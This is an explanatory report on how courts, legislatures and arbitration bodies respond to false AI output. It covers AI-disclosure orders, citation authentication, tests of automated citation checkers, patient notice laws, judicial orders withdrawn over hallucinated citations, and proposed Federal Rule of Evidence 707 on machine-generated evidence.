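| California | Lawyer reads every cited authority | Bill, passed by the Senate in January 2026 |

### Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition

Nina Wang, a federal trial judge in Denver, has one of the more demanding orders. Since December 2025, her *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has required a certificate with every filing, even if nobody used AI. Everyone who helped draft the filing must sign the certificate. If they used generative AI, each must certify that a person reviewed the AI's language for accuracy and that all citations "reference actual non-fictitious cases". One of Wang's sample certificates names ChatGPT and adds that the client agreed to its use. Wang may strike a filing that lacks a proper certificate, but the party can correct it and file again.

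The plaintiff in *Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition* asked Wang to lift the order. He argued that it compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment, denied him due process and equal protection, amounted to a judge making law, and intruded on work product, the preparatory material that the other side in a lawsuit normally cannot see. On April 17, 2026, Wang rejected these arguments in one sentence as "without merit".

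The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (2026) gives the reasoning she left out. Court rules already make lawyers state a brief's word count, when they served it on the other side, and who paid for a brief from an outside group. The First Amendment generally does not restrict such rules, though it might restrict an order to express a viewpoint, such as a requirement to put the Pledge of Allegiance in every brief.

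The free speech argument looks weak, but Hessert settles little, because Wang was ruling on her own order and other judges need not follow a trial court's decision. Neither she nor the blog explained why a disclosure could never reveal work product. The work product objection is stronger against an order like Vaden's, because an opponent who sees which passages AI drafted could learn something about how the lawyer built the argument.

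### Arguments for and against disclosure

The best argument for disclosure is that it makes errors easier to trace. Courts rarely learn which tool produced an error. If every filing followed Fuentes's rule, an investigator could start with the name of the tool and the task the lawyer gave it.

Because an order like Wang's requires everyone to answer yes or no, a clerk could also count the filings that disclose AI use and calculate what share of them contained false citations. A rule that requires a statement only from AI users is less useful for this, since a missing statement could mean either that the filer didn't use AI or that they ignored the rule.

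Disclosure also warns the reader. A judge or opposing lawyer who knows that AI drafted a brief may check it more closely. The warning loses its value as AI use spreads, because if nearly every brief has the label, a judge cannot use it to choose which ones to check. While only some briefs have it, the extra scrutiny falls on honest users, and a lawyer who does not disclose using AI, as Hersh did not at first, avoids it.

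Critics also point out that lawyers already have a duty to check their citations. The National Law Review argues that a lawyer who recklessly files unchecked citations is already breaking Rule 11, and that one more certificate would not change that lawyer's behaviour. This is probably right about reckless lawyers, but a certificate may do more for people who do not know the risk, because they have to read a sentence about fictitious cases before signing. It also makes dishonesty easier to prove. A lawyer who falsely certifies that someone checked the citations has moved from carelessness towards lying, and Colorado's treatment of Crabill shows how much dishonesty can add to a penalty.

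The Judicature article objects that some disclosure orders do not make clear which tools count. A lawyer might use Grammarly to tidy a paragraph, or search a database with a built-in AI feature, and not know whether to report it. The article argues that procedural rules should not depend on a particular technology, and correctly predicted in 2023 that word processors and search engines would soon have generative AI built in. It also warns that disclosure rules discourage people from using tools that could save clients money and help people without a lawyer.

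People without lawyers have the most to lose from a badly written rule. They must find out that the judge has an order, understand it and comply with it, and Starr would strike their filings if they did not. They also have less access to the databases needed to check cases. Liu and colleagues report that commercial providers can charge up to $100 per query and that the federal courts' own records system charges by the page. A tribunal in Ontario could fairly say that checking a case takes "a simple search" because a free public database holds most recent Canadian judgments, but American courts can't assume that.

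Finally, a court learns that a disclosure is false only after the document has been filed. The National Law Review cites more than 1,500 American cases and concludes from the continuing errors that disclosure rules of every kind are failing. That figure looks like the worldwide total, since UNC Law Library's American count in the same month was far lower. Even a correct count could not show whether the rules work, because it does not compare courts with and without them.

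Researchers could make that comparison in Florida, where, before June 2026, some circuits required disclosure and others did not, under the same state procedural rules. They could sample filings from both groups, as in the test proposed for Oregon's fines, and include some from before any of the orders, in case the circuits that issued them already had more errors.

Until someone does this, Florida's general wording looks safer as a basic rule. It covers errors from any source, it won't go out of date as software changes, and nobody has to decide whether a spelling checker counts as AI. Courts can recover much of the lost traceability by requiring the tool's name once an error is found.

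### Citation authentication

Every rule described so far relies on the filer's word. Citation authentication instead requires the filer to submit a copy of every cited case with the brief. In the National Law Review's proposal, the federal courts' filing system would compare the brief's table of authorities with the attached copies and reject the filing if a case were missing.

The proposal's main advantage is that a court would catch a fake case before an opponent spends money answering it. According to the article, lawyers would need more time and court files would grow, but lawyers have to open each case anyway and can save a copy when they do. The burden would be greater for a self-represented person whose AI tool cited a decision available only on a paid service.

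Mata is a counterexample to the article's further claim that a hallucinated case has no text and so could never pass. When Castel ordered LoDuca to produce the decisions, LoDuca filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written. A system that only looked for a matching file in the folder would have accepted "Varghese". To catch it, the court would have to compare each attachment with an independent source, such as the issuing court's own records.

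Inaccuracies are harder to catch, because the cited case exists and the filer can attach it. *Singh v. Gonzales*, which one brief in the Ninth Circuit appeal cited on a subject the case does not address, would have passed, as would every authority in Howe's brief in Farris. Attached copies would still help expose invented quotations, since software can search them for the exact words. That search would have caught the three false quotations in Farris, but catching Howe's claim that the court reversed a sentence it had upheld would require a person or program that can interpret the opinion.

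### Automated citation checkers

Liu and colleagues tested whether AI can check legal citations. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021 and planted errors in half of them, including nonexistent cases, names that did not match the reference, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and false descriptions of a ruling. They added 300 AI-written statements of what a case had decided. They then gave several models search tools, including access to CourtListener, and tested them on 390 of the items.

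| System | Planted errors it caught | Share of its flags that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67% | 83% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 65% | 71% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 63% | 24% |

GPT-5 caught the most false citations, but about six in ten of its flags were false alarms. Without the search tools, it caught only 58% of the false citations. About a quarter of all citations in this test were false. False citations should be rarer in ordinary filings, so an even larger share of the flags would be wrong.

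Almost all the models found more than 80% of the nonexistent cases and mismatched names. They did much worse on wrong page numbers, of which even GPT-5 found only 53%. GPT-5 caught 95% of altered quotations and 83% of false descriptions, while weaker models found only about half of these. Part of the trouble is that one in five of the opinions the systems retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. Official page numbers often exist only in commercial databases.

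Gaps in free databases also produce false accusations. The test included 132 real citations that a CourtListener lookup could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as hallucinated, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. A person without a lawyer, who is likely to depend on free sources, could be accused of fabricating a real but obscure case.

*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested 14 configurations of leading models on whether a cited text supported a claim. It removed the access problem by giving the models the text of the cited document, or of the cited page when the citation named one. The models detected an unrelated case 93% to 100% of the time. When only the page was wrong, they detected the error 37% to 61% of the time in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. They tended to accept a wrong page if it was on the same topic. GPT-5.4, set to reason at length, still missed 40% of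 the wrong pages in court opinions.

These figures show that software, like human readers, catches fabrications more easily than inaccuracies. They don't measure how often a checker would miss a serious misrepresentation, because a wrong page is a minor fault if the case supports the claim elsewhere. Catching an inaccuracy requires judging what a passage means, and people don't always agree on that. In a small sample, three legal analysts matched Verma's expected answers 88% of the time for court opinions and 84% for briefs.

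There is also a trade-off between missed errors and false alarms. In court opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged 4% of sound citations, the lowest share of any model, but also caught the fewest wrong pages. GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages but wrongly flagged 35% of sound citations.

Even the 4% rate is too high for a system that rejects filings automatically. If a brief has 30 sound citations and the checker's mistakes are independent, the chance that it wrongly flags at least one is 1 − 0.96³⁰, or about 71%, so the system would reject most accurate briefs of that length. Companies have released stronger models since these tests, and the rates have probably improved, but a court should measure them on its own filings before letting software reject any.

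A checker is more useful for initial screening. The filing system could look up each citation and send those it can't find to the filer, who could correct them or supply a copy of the source before the brief goes to a judge. Clerks could use a second tool to list the citations whose support looks doubtful, then read those cases themselves. Liu and colleagues tested only short excerpts, typically with two citations, and GPT-5 ran out of its allotted steps on 30% of the excerpts. The longest brief they collected had more than 1,000 citations.

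### Telling patients about AI

Disclosure rules in medicine are meant for patients, who usually cannot check the AI's output. An opposing lawyer can look up a cited case, but few patients can tell whether a message about their test results is right.

California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' practices that use generative AI to communicate with patients about clinical information. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it, along with instructions for reaching a human. The notice goes at the top of a letter or email and at the start and end of an audio message, and it stays on screen during a chat. Messages about appointments and billing are exempt, as are messages that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed. The Medical Board of California handles violations by doctors.

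Two Texas laws require health care providers to tell patients when they use AI. Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, covers practitioners who use AI for diagnosis, including recommendations based on a patient's medical record. They must also review the records that the AI creates. House Bill 149, in force since January 2026, covers AI used in relation to a health care service or treatment. The provider must tell the patient by the date of the first treatment, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. Its wording draws on a duty on government agencies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, so it is unclear how far the law covers software that patients never deal with, such as a program that sorts scans.

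California waives the notice if a person reviews the message, while Texas requires doctors to tell patients about AI even after checking everything. California's exemption gives clinics a reason to have someone read each message, but then neither the patient nor an investigator who sees only the message learns that AI drafted it. Texas patients are told about AI, but a general notice on the first visit does not show which later advice involved it.

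The evidence about these notices mostly concerns how patients feel. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) surveyed members of a patient panel at Duke University's health system. Patients slightly preferred AI-drafted replies, but were slightly less satisfied with a reply when told that AI had written it. The survey did not test whether a notice helps anyone catch a mistake.

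California's exemption also assumes that reviewers notice errors. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, gave 20 primary care doctors a simulated inbox with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained planted errors. Most of the doctors missed each error. The simulation was small, but a clinic could repeat it cheaply with its own staff. A regulator could ask for the results before accepting that a message "read and reviewed" by a clinician needs no notice.

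## When an institution's own staff rely on false AI output

When a lawyer files a brief that cites invented cases, the opposing lawyers and the judge have a chance to catch the error before it affects the outcome. If the error is in a judge's own order, that chance has passed, because the order takes effect when court staff enter it on the docket, the official list of documents in a case. Anyone it harms can ask the same judge to correct it or can appeal, which takes time and money. Rule 11, which lets courts sanction lawyers for improper filings, does not apply to judges. The judge also has to investigate their own staff and decide how much to tell the public.

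### Two withdrawn federal orders

In the summer of 2025, two federal trial judges withdrew orders after lawyers pointed out errors in them. One was Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey, who on June 30 refused to dismiss a suit by investors in the drug company CorMedix. The investors claimed that the company's directors and officers had misled them while it sought approval for a treatment for catheter infections, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*.

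On July 22, CorMedix's lawyers sent Judge Neals a list of errors in his opinion. Senator Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, later set out the errors in a letter to the judge (Grassley, 2025). The opinion contained quotations that did not appear in the decisions it cited, and it said courts had denied motions to dismiss that they had granted. It also attributed to the defendants two statements that the investors had never accused them of making, including that CorMedix had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". Neals took the opinion off the docket on July 23, and on August 19 he issued a new one with the same result.

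On July 20, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued an order temporarily blocking a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. According to a second letter from Grassley (2025), the order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not in the case, misquoted the law, and relied on declarations (sworn written statements) by four people who appear nowhere in the record. The defendants asked for a correction on July 22, and Wingate replaced the order the next day.

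He also removed the original from public view. When the defendants asked him to restore it and explain what had happened, he refused, calling the mistakes "clerical" and writing, "No further explanation is warranted." A month later, in another case assigned to Wingate, a magistrate judge ordered a lawyer whose brief cited nonexistent authorities to explain the errors under oath.

### What the judges told the Senate

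Grassley sent both judges detailed questions on October 6. They replied two weeks later through Robert Conrad, director of the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts.

Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research. The intern had broken the law school's policy and Neals's own ban on generative AI, which he had given his staff only verbally. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk, who helps a judge research and draft, had used the AI search tool Perplexity to compile public documents from the case. Both judges said that someone had docketed an early draft by mistake, before the usual review.

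The two letters contain several almost identical sentences, so they are not fully independent accounts. Neither judge explained how an unreviewed draft reached the docket or said whether he had checked other work by the same person. Wingate wrote that "clerical" meant a failure to confirm information, as opposed to faulty legal reasoning. That description understates the error, since the order relied on witnesses who were not in the case.

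Neals did answer one of Grassley's complaints. The senator had written that the August opinion never mentioned the withdrawn one, and Neals quoted a footnote that did.

Both judges said they removed the faulty orders so that nobody, including people without lawyers, would cite them. The concern is reasonable, as the spread of the fake "Varghese" opinion showed, but a copy marked "withdrawn" would have warned readers and preserved the record. The public can still find both orders only because lawyers had attached them to other filings.

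Neals and Wingate took about three months to mention AI, and did so only after a senator asked. They were far less candid than the judges in *Lnu* later demanded that lawyers be.

### The administrative office's guidance

Conrad (2025) told the committee that his office had sent interim guidance on AI to all federal courts on July 31, 2025. That was eight days after the two judges withdrew their orders and two months before Grassley wrote to them, so the Senate inquiry did not prompt it. An AI task force of judges and court staff wrote the guidance, which allows people to use and experiment with AI but cautions them against delegating decisions to it. It recommends that they independently verify all output, reminds them that they are accountable for the result, and asks them to consider whether to disclose AI use. It also encourages courts to consider defining the tasks for which staff may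 use approved tools.

*Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (Dixon, Goddard and colleagues, 2025) had also given judges and their staff guidelines in February, four months before Neals's faulty opinion.

Conrad also wrote that his office did not systematically track official action by judges over AI errors in court filings. In a speech reproduced in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Senator Grassley asked for firmer guidance for judges. He also praised a New York judge for adopting a new rule after his inquiry, but that rule requires lawyers to disclose AI use and does not cover errors by a judge's staff.

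### Payne v. State

In Georgia, false citations from a prosecutor's work ended up in a court order. Hannah Payne, sentenced to life in prison plus 13 years for crimes including the murder of Kenneth Herring, asked for a new trial. Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney in Clayton County, opposed the request and drafted an order for the trial judge to issue. The judge denied Payne's motion on September 12, 2025, in an order that was largely Leslie's draft. In *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (2026), the Georgia Supreme Court identified nine citations in the order that either did not exist or did not support the point they were cited for.

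The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that Chief Justice Nels Peterson asked Leslie about the citations at the appeal hearing in March 2026. She said she did not believe they had been in her draft, and that someone had revised it. The justices ordered a written explanation. A week later she admitted that she had used AI for the draft order and her trial court briefs without verifying the citations. She listed 12 more false citations in those briefs and withdrew nine authorities from her appeal brief. Law360's *Ga. Prosecutor Suspended Over AI Errors In Murder Case* reported that she also argued that removing the false authorities did not affect whether the trial court's ruling was correct.

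On May 5 the justices set the order aside and told the trial court to issue a new one, which neither side's lawyers may draft. Payne gets a new ruling on her motion, but not automatically a new trial. The justices suspended Leslie from practising before them for six months and required her to complete 12 extra hours of training.

The court also admonished Leslie's office. The district attorney had already apologised, disciplined Leslie and promised a policy on AI. Two justices dissented from the admonishment of the office because they thought a district attorney must be able to rely on her staff. The majority replied that Leslie had filed the documents on the office's behalf.

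The justices did not penalise the trial judge, although the false citations gained legal force only when the judge adopted them. They "strongly encourage[d]" trial courts to review proposed orders carefully and left any discipline to the state bar and the commission that handles complaints about judges.

### The annulled Quebec award

People who go to arbitration, where the parties choose a private decision-maker, have even fewer remedies. In Quebec, they cannot appeal an arbitrator's award. They can ask a court to annul it, but only on a few listed grounds, which do not include errors of law.

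The operator of a residential care home claimed about C$1.2 million from a Montreal health authority, saying it had places available for 23 months but was not paid for them. In August 2025 the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim because the operator had missed a 90-day deadline to give notice of a dispute. In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), Judge Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court found that all the authorities supporting Jeanniot's own reasoning were fictitious. They were an article, three court decisions and an arbitration award.

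Sheehan reasoned that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that person's own decision. Writing the reasons is part of deciding, since people often discover that a first impression was wrong when they try to justify it. An arbitrator may use clerks and research tools, but may not delegate the reasoning. Because every cited authority was false, Sheehan inferred that Jeanniot had delegated his role to AI. He found the breach serious and likely to have affected the result, because a proper review of the case law might have changed the arbitrator's mind. In April 2026 he annulled the award and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

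The inference about delegation is the weakest step. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) reports Jeanniot's account that he wrote the award himself, then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities and did not check them. If that is true, the tool added support for a decision he had already made. Sheehan's point about the effect on the result still holds, because Jeanniot might have reconsidered if he had looked for real cases. But he might also have reached the same result, since Quebec's Court of Appeal has upheld a similar notice requirement.

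Sheehan said that not every award with false references should fail, for instance if AI played a minimal part, and that a court hearing an ordinary appeal might uphold an award despite the breach if the decision was correct. Mayer Brown describes the case as the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning.

| Decision | Who used AI | Time until withdrawn or set aside | Consequence for the AI user | Consequence for the person who issued it |
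|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorMedix opinion | Law school intern | 23 days | Action by the judge, details not public | None announced |
| Mississippi order | Law clerk | 3 days | Action by the judge, details not public | None announced |
| Payne order | Prosecutor | Nearly 8 months | Six-month suspension from one court, plus training | None in the ruling |
| Quebec award | Arbitrator | About 8 months | None in the ruling, apart from losing the case | Same person |

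### How many federal judges use AI

Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed judges in December 2025 for *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*. They drew a random sample of 502 from a list of 1,738, matching the list's proportions of bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges. They received 112 replies (22.3%), only six of them from appeals judges.

Among the judges who replied to the survey, 61.6% had used at least one of 12 listed AI tools in their judicial work. This includes 19.6% who used them rarely, and only 22.4% used them weekly or daily. The most common tool was Westlaw's AI research product. Legal research was a use for 30%, while two judges said they used AI to draft documents filed in cases. The 61.6% figure therefore doesn't measure how many judges write opinions with AI.

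The survey may also overstate or understate use. In a later question, 51% said they did not use AI in their work, including 15 judges who had just reported using one of the tools. Chance alone could move a result near 50% by nine points either way.

The larger uncertainty comes from the 390 judges who did not reply. The share of the whole sample that had used AI would be 14% (69 of 502) if none of them had, and 91% if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey does not measure how much these judges differ from those who answered. Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) limits the finding to judges who responded, while the headline of Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* extends it to federal judges in general.

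The survey is even weaker on staff, who caused both of the 2025 errors, because it relied on judges to report what their staff did. Some judges wrote that they did not know. One described a clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, had an AI tool write another version, in which 10 of the 11 cited cases were fake.

Four months after the interim guidance, a quarter of the judges who answered a survey had no official policy on AI use by their staff. A third permitted staff to use AI, 20.4% formally banned it and 17.6% discouraged it. Most said that court administrators had not offered them AI training or that they were unsure.

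### Safeguards inside courts

After the errors, Neals put his ban in writing and strengthened his review process. Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently, and staff must print every cited case from Westlaw and attach it.

Both judges already had several levels of review, but the faulty drafts skipped them. More review will help only if nobody can docket an order without it. A court could set its filing system to reject an order unless the judge has recorded approval of that exact version.

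Checking a draft against Wingate's printed cases would reveal an invented case, but it would not have caught the false parties, the misquoted law or the missing witnesses in his own order. The second clerk has to compare the draft with the statute and the case file to catch those errors.

Neals's intern had ignored two bans, so a third may not achieve much, although a written rule is easier to enforce. Neals distinguishes generative AI from ordinary research tools whose AI features users cannot avoid. Some judges and law professors think courts would gain more by embracing the technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025).

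Approved tools can protect confidential information, but staff still have to check the citations, as Howe's use of Westlaw's platform in *Farris* showed. Williams's case in Mississippi showed that training doesn't remove the need to check them either.

California's Rule of Court 10.430 requires any state court that allows generative AI to adopt a policy on its use. The policy must bar staff from entering confidential information into public AI systems and require them to take reasonable steps to verify the output. It covers judges except when they are deciding cases, which falls under a separate, advisory standard. If a court published its policy, a litigant could at least see which check someone had skipped.

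None of these measures deals directly with the problem in *Payne*, where the draft came from outside the court. Judges could extend citation authentication to proposed orders and have a clerk read the attached cases before the judge signs.

### Whether to treat insiders and outsiders alike

Unlike the lawyers whom courts have fined or suspended, Neals and Wingate faced only public criticism and a senator's questions. They announced no penalty for themselves and gave no details of what happened to their staff.

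Grassley argues that judges deserve at least the same standard as lawyers because their orders bind people. He says lawyers cannot excuse a bad brief by blaming a paralegal, and judges also put their names on their orders. He adds that both faulty orders were discovered because the parties had the money and legal talent to challenge them. A poor person, or someone without a lawyer, might never have found the errors.

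Neals, however, wrote that he had withdrawn his opinion quickly enough to avoid irreparable harm. Judges can also undo their errors in a way that lawyers cannot, and they gain nothing from a false citation, whereas a lawyer's false citation may help a client win. The dissenting justices in *Payne* thought the district attorney's prompt discipline and preventive measures were enough.

Judicial independence is another reason for caution. If politicians could fine a judge for a faulty order, they could use the same power against rulings they disliked. Wingate had blocked a politically contested law, so it would have been hard to tell a penalty for carelessness from a penalty for the ruling itself.

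That argument applies to penalties and doesn't justify withholding an explanation. A judge can name the tool, say who used it and which checks failed, and leave a marked copy of the faulty order on the docket without losing independence. Courts already demand this information from lawyers, often under oath. So that judges don't investigate themselves, a court could ask a judge from another district to check other orders by the same staff and publish the findings. Conrad's office could then collect these reports, giving the judiciary its first national count of its own AI errors.

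## Deciding whether machine output is reliable enough to be evidence

Anyone with a legal database can check whether a cited case exists, but courts have no such database for checking an AI system's factual conclusions, such as a report that a face in a security video matches the defendant's. The judge has to decide whether the process behind the conclusion is reliable enough for a jury to hear the result. American courts already do this for human experts, and much of the debate about AI evidence is over what to do when no expert testifies.

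### Rule 702 and the Daubert standard

Most witnesses may testify only about what they saw, heard or did. Experts may also give opinions, which jurors can find hard to judge. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence therefore requires the judge to screen expert testimony first. The party offering it must show that, more likely than not:

- the expert's specialist knowledge will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a fact
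- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data
- it comes from reliable principles and methods
- the opinion applies those methods reliably to the facts of the case

An expert can meet some of these requirements and fail others. For example, an accountant might use a standard method but have only half of a company's books, or have all the books but apply the method to the wrong years.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges consider whether anyone has tested a method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it errs, what standards control its use, and how widely its field accepts it. A method need not satisfy all five. Some states, including New York and Washington, use the older *Frye* test, which depends mainly on whether specialists in the field generally accept the method.

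*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that many judges left juries to decide whether expert testimony met Rule 702's requirements, so rulemakers added the more-likely-than-not standard to the rule's text in 2023. Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee, a panel of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules.

### Experts who rely on AI

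When an expert uses AI, Rule 702 or its state equivalent applies as usual, and several experts have failed the test.

In *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 dispute in Saratoga County, New York, over the management of a family trust, an expert used Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to cross-check his calculation of damages. He could not remember what he had typed, name the sources Copilot had used or explain how it worked. The judge asked Copilot the same investment question several times and got a different answer each time, ranging from about $948,000 to $951,000. These answers differed by only roughly 0.3%, so the expert's missing records were probably a bigger problem, because nobody could reconstruct what he had done. The court found no evidence that Copilot was reliable in general or in this case. It also held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that a *Frye* hearing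 should come first.

The meeting papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) include a lawyers' article that pairs *Weber* with *Jackson v. NuVasive*, a patent case in Delaware federal court. A damages expert in that case used two software tools to value eight patents. He could not explain how the first calculated its "Combined Patent Impact" score. He understood the second, but he gave all its inputs equal weight, including the number of inventors on each patent, without showing that they were related to a patent's value. The judge excluded his testimony. An expert therefore has to understand the tool and justify using it for the question in dispute.

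False citations can discredit an expert as well as a lawyer. Law360's *Bot Errors Doom Expert's Credibility In Tainted-Supplement Suit* reports that a Washington federal judge ended an Army nurse's claim that a company had sold supplements containing amphetamines. The judge concluded that a key expert had destroyed his credibility by submitting a report with false citations generated by AI. The nurse's lawyers had recently been sanctioned for similar errors.

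### State v. Puloka

Joshua Puloka, on trial for murder after a shooting outside a bar near Seattle in 2021, claimed self-defence. His lawyers offered a bystander's phone video that an editor had sharpened with a commercial program from Topaz Labs. In March 2024 Judge Leroy McCullough of King County Superior Court refused to let the jury see the sharpened version.

The prosecution's forensic video analyst testified that the software had added and removed information. The enhanced version had about 16 times as many pixels as the original. The defence's editor had no forensic training and did not know what videos the program's makers had used to train it. McCullough applied the *Frye* test and found that forensic video analysts did not accept the technique. He also thought the evidence could confuse the jury and lead to a trial within a trial about the software.

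A juror watching the enhanced video could not tell which details the phone had recorded and which the software had predicted, though the predictions may have been correct. In a self-defence case, a few pixels near someone's hand could matter a great deal. The ruling did not affect the original recording.

### DNA-mixture software

Courts have been far more willing to accept software that analyses mixtures of DNA. A swab from a gun often contains DNA from several people, in unequal and tiny amounts. Programs such as STRmix and TrueAllele model how each possible combination of people would produce the laboratory's readings, and report a likelihood ratio:

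LR = P(readings, if the suspect contributed) ÷ P(readings, if an unrelated person contributed instead)

A likelihood ratio of 1,000 means that the readings are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect's DNA is in the mixture than if it is not, not that the odds of guilt are 1,000 to 1.

Developers can test such software on mixtures they make from known people's DNA in known proportions. The program should give high ratios for contributors and ratios below 1 for people whose DNA is absent. In 2018 a group led by STRmix's developers pooled 2,825 mixtures, each with DNA from three to six people, that 31 laboratories had used to check the program. Its ratios became less decisive as the amount of DNA fell or the number of contributors rose, as they should when there is less information.

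That study was a response to a 2016 report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The council had found good evidence of validity only for mixtures of up to three people in which each person supplied at least 20% of the DNA.

In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), the Sixth Circuit reversed a trial judge who had excluded results from the DNA software STRmix. The suspect's alleged share of the DNA on a gun was 7%. The judges applied the *Daubert* test for expert evidence and cited a study that compared DNA mixtures with about 300,000 people who had not contributed to them. STRmix correctly excluded 99.1%. Most of the other 2,700 or so received low likelihood ratios, while the ratio in Gissantaner's case was 49 million. An overall error rate is therefore a poor measure of the strength of one result, and a court should ask how often the software gives someone who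 did not contribute DNA a ratio as high as the one in the case.

Critics accept much of this testing but object that developers wrote much of the published research and that outsiders have limited access to the data. In a 2021 draft review, the National Institute of Standards and Technology said that too little data was public to assess independently how reliable the methods are. Laboratory mixtures can also be cleaner than crime-scene samples, and analysts usually have to estimate how many people contributed to a sample, and the estimate can be wrong.

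Defendants have also asked to see the source code, because validation on one set of samples can miss a fault that affects others. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to let defence experts examine TrueAllele's code under conditions that protected the company's secrets.

### Output that arrives without an expert

In all these cases, an expert presented the results, but a party might instead call the person who operated the software. Furman's report gives the example of a facial recognition match presented by someone who "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works. Under Rule 902(13), a party can submit some computer output with a written certificate instead of a live witness.

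Rule 702 covers expert testimony, so it does not clearly apply in either situation. The rules on authenticity do apply, but they require much less. A party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party says it is. One of those rules mentions showing that a process "produces an accurate result", but that showing has to meet only the same low standard.

The hearsay rule excludes most second-hand statements, but it covers only statements by people. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a forthcoming article by Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School, who points out that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. Oddly, a party with a poorly tested tool may therefore be better off without an expert who would have to defend it.

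### The text of proposed Rule 707

On May 2, 2025, the committee voted 8 to 1 to seek public comment on a new Rule 707, with the Justice Department opposed, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The rule would apply when a party offered "machine-generated evidence" without an expert. The court could admit the evidence only if it met the four requirements of Rule 702, which would govern the same conclusion if a witness gave it.

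The draft exempted simple scientific instruments, which an early version quoted by Law360 called "basic". Without an exemption, someone might have to prove that a thermometer or a digital scale is reliable. But neither "simple" nor "basic" makes clear to a judge whether the exemption covers a breath-alcohol device or a heart monitor, which may contain complicated software.

The committee held two hearings in January 2026 and received 59 written comments by the February deadline. Three supported the rule as written, 27 requested changes and 27 opposed it.

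### Arguments over the rule

The Justice Department argues that the problem has not yet appeared in court. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, told the committee in May 2026 that judges can already require an expert under Rule 611, which gives them control over how parties present evidence. She also worried that the rule would cover many technologies that prosecutors routinely use and that combine AI with other software. A witness quoted in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) thought it unlikely that anyone would take the risk of offering such evidence without an expert.

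Federal public defenders say the problem already exists. Nicole Owens, the federal defender for Idaho, used the example of Cellebrite, a tool that copies the contents of phones. She thought a straight copy might need no expert, but if someone feeds the copy into an AI tool to infer relationships between people, she considered the result an opinion that should meet Rule 702's requirements. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association also told the committee that the problem exists now, especially in criminal cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* reports that the college endorsed proposed Rule 707 to stop parties from using AI to avoid the safeguards that apply to human experts.

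Most criticism of the wording concerned the term "machine-generated". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, objected that, taken literally, it covers a computer printout. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, warned that it would also cover location data, surveillance footage and electronic health records, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses*, an article partly written with AI. Injury claims often depend on such records, and paying an expert to vouch for each one would make small cases too expensive to pursue.

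Some opponents thought the rule would backfire. The Washington Legal Foundation supported its goals but argued that it would encourage unreliable evidence, and several commenters feared that it would give parties an official way to do without experts. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who has advised the committee on the rule, replied in her comment letter that "the status quo already allows this", quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She suggested that the rule cover "computer-generated conclusions" instead, which would exclude emails and plain copies of data.

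Bellin would leave Rule 702 alone and extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, so courts would exclude them unless an exception applied. Furman's committee doubts that hearsay law fits, because the usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker, which is impossible with a program. Bellin's approach has the advantage of excluding the officer's ChatGPT story by default. But some hearsay exceptions depend on whether a statement is trustworthy, so judges would still need a way to assess the software.

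The Justice Department is probably right that such evidence is uncommon in federal trials, but trials are a poor measure of how often it is used. Most federal criminal cases end in guilty pleas, and a defendant may plead guilty after seeing an AI match that no judge has examined. Leaving the matter to each judge's discretion also favours parties who can afford to contest the evidence.

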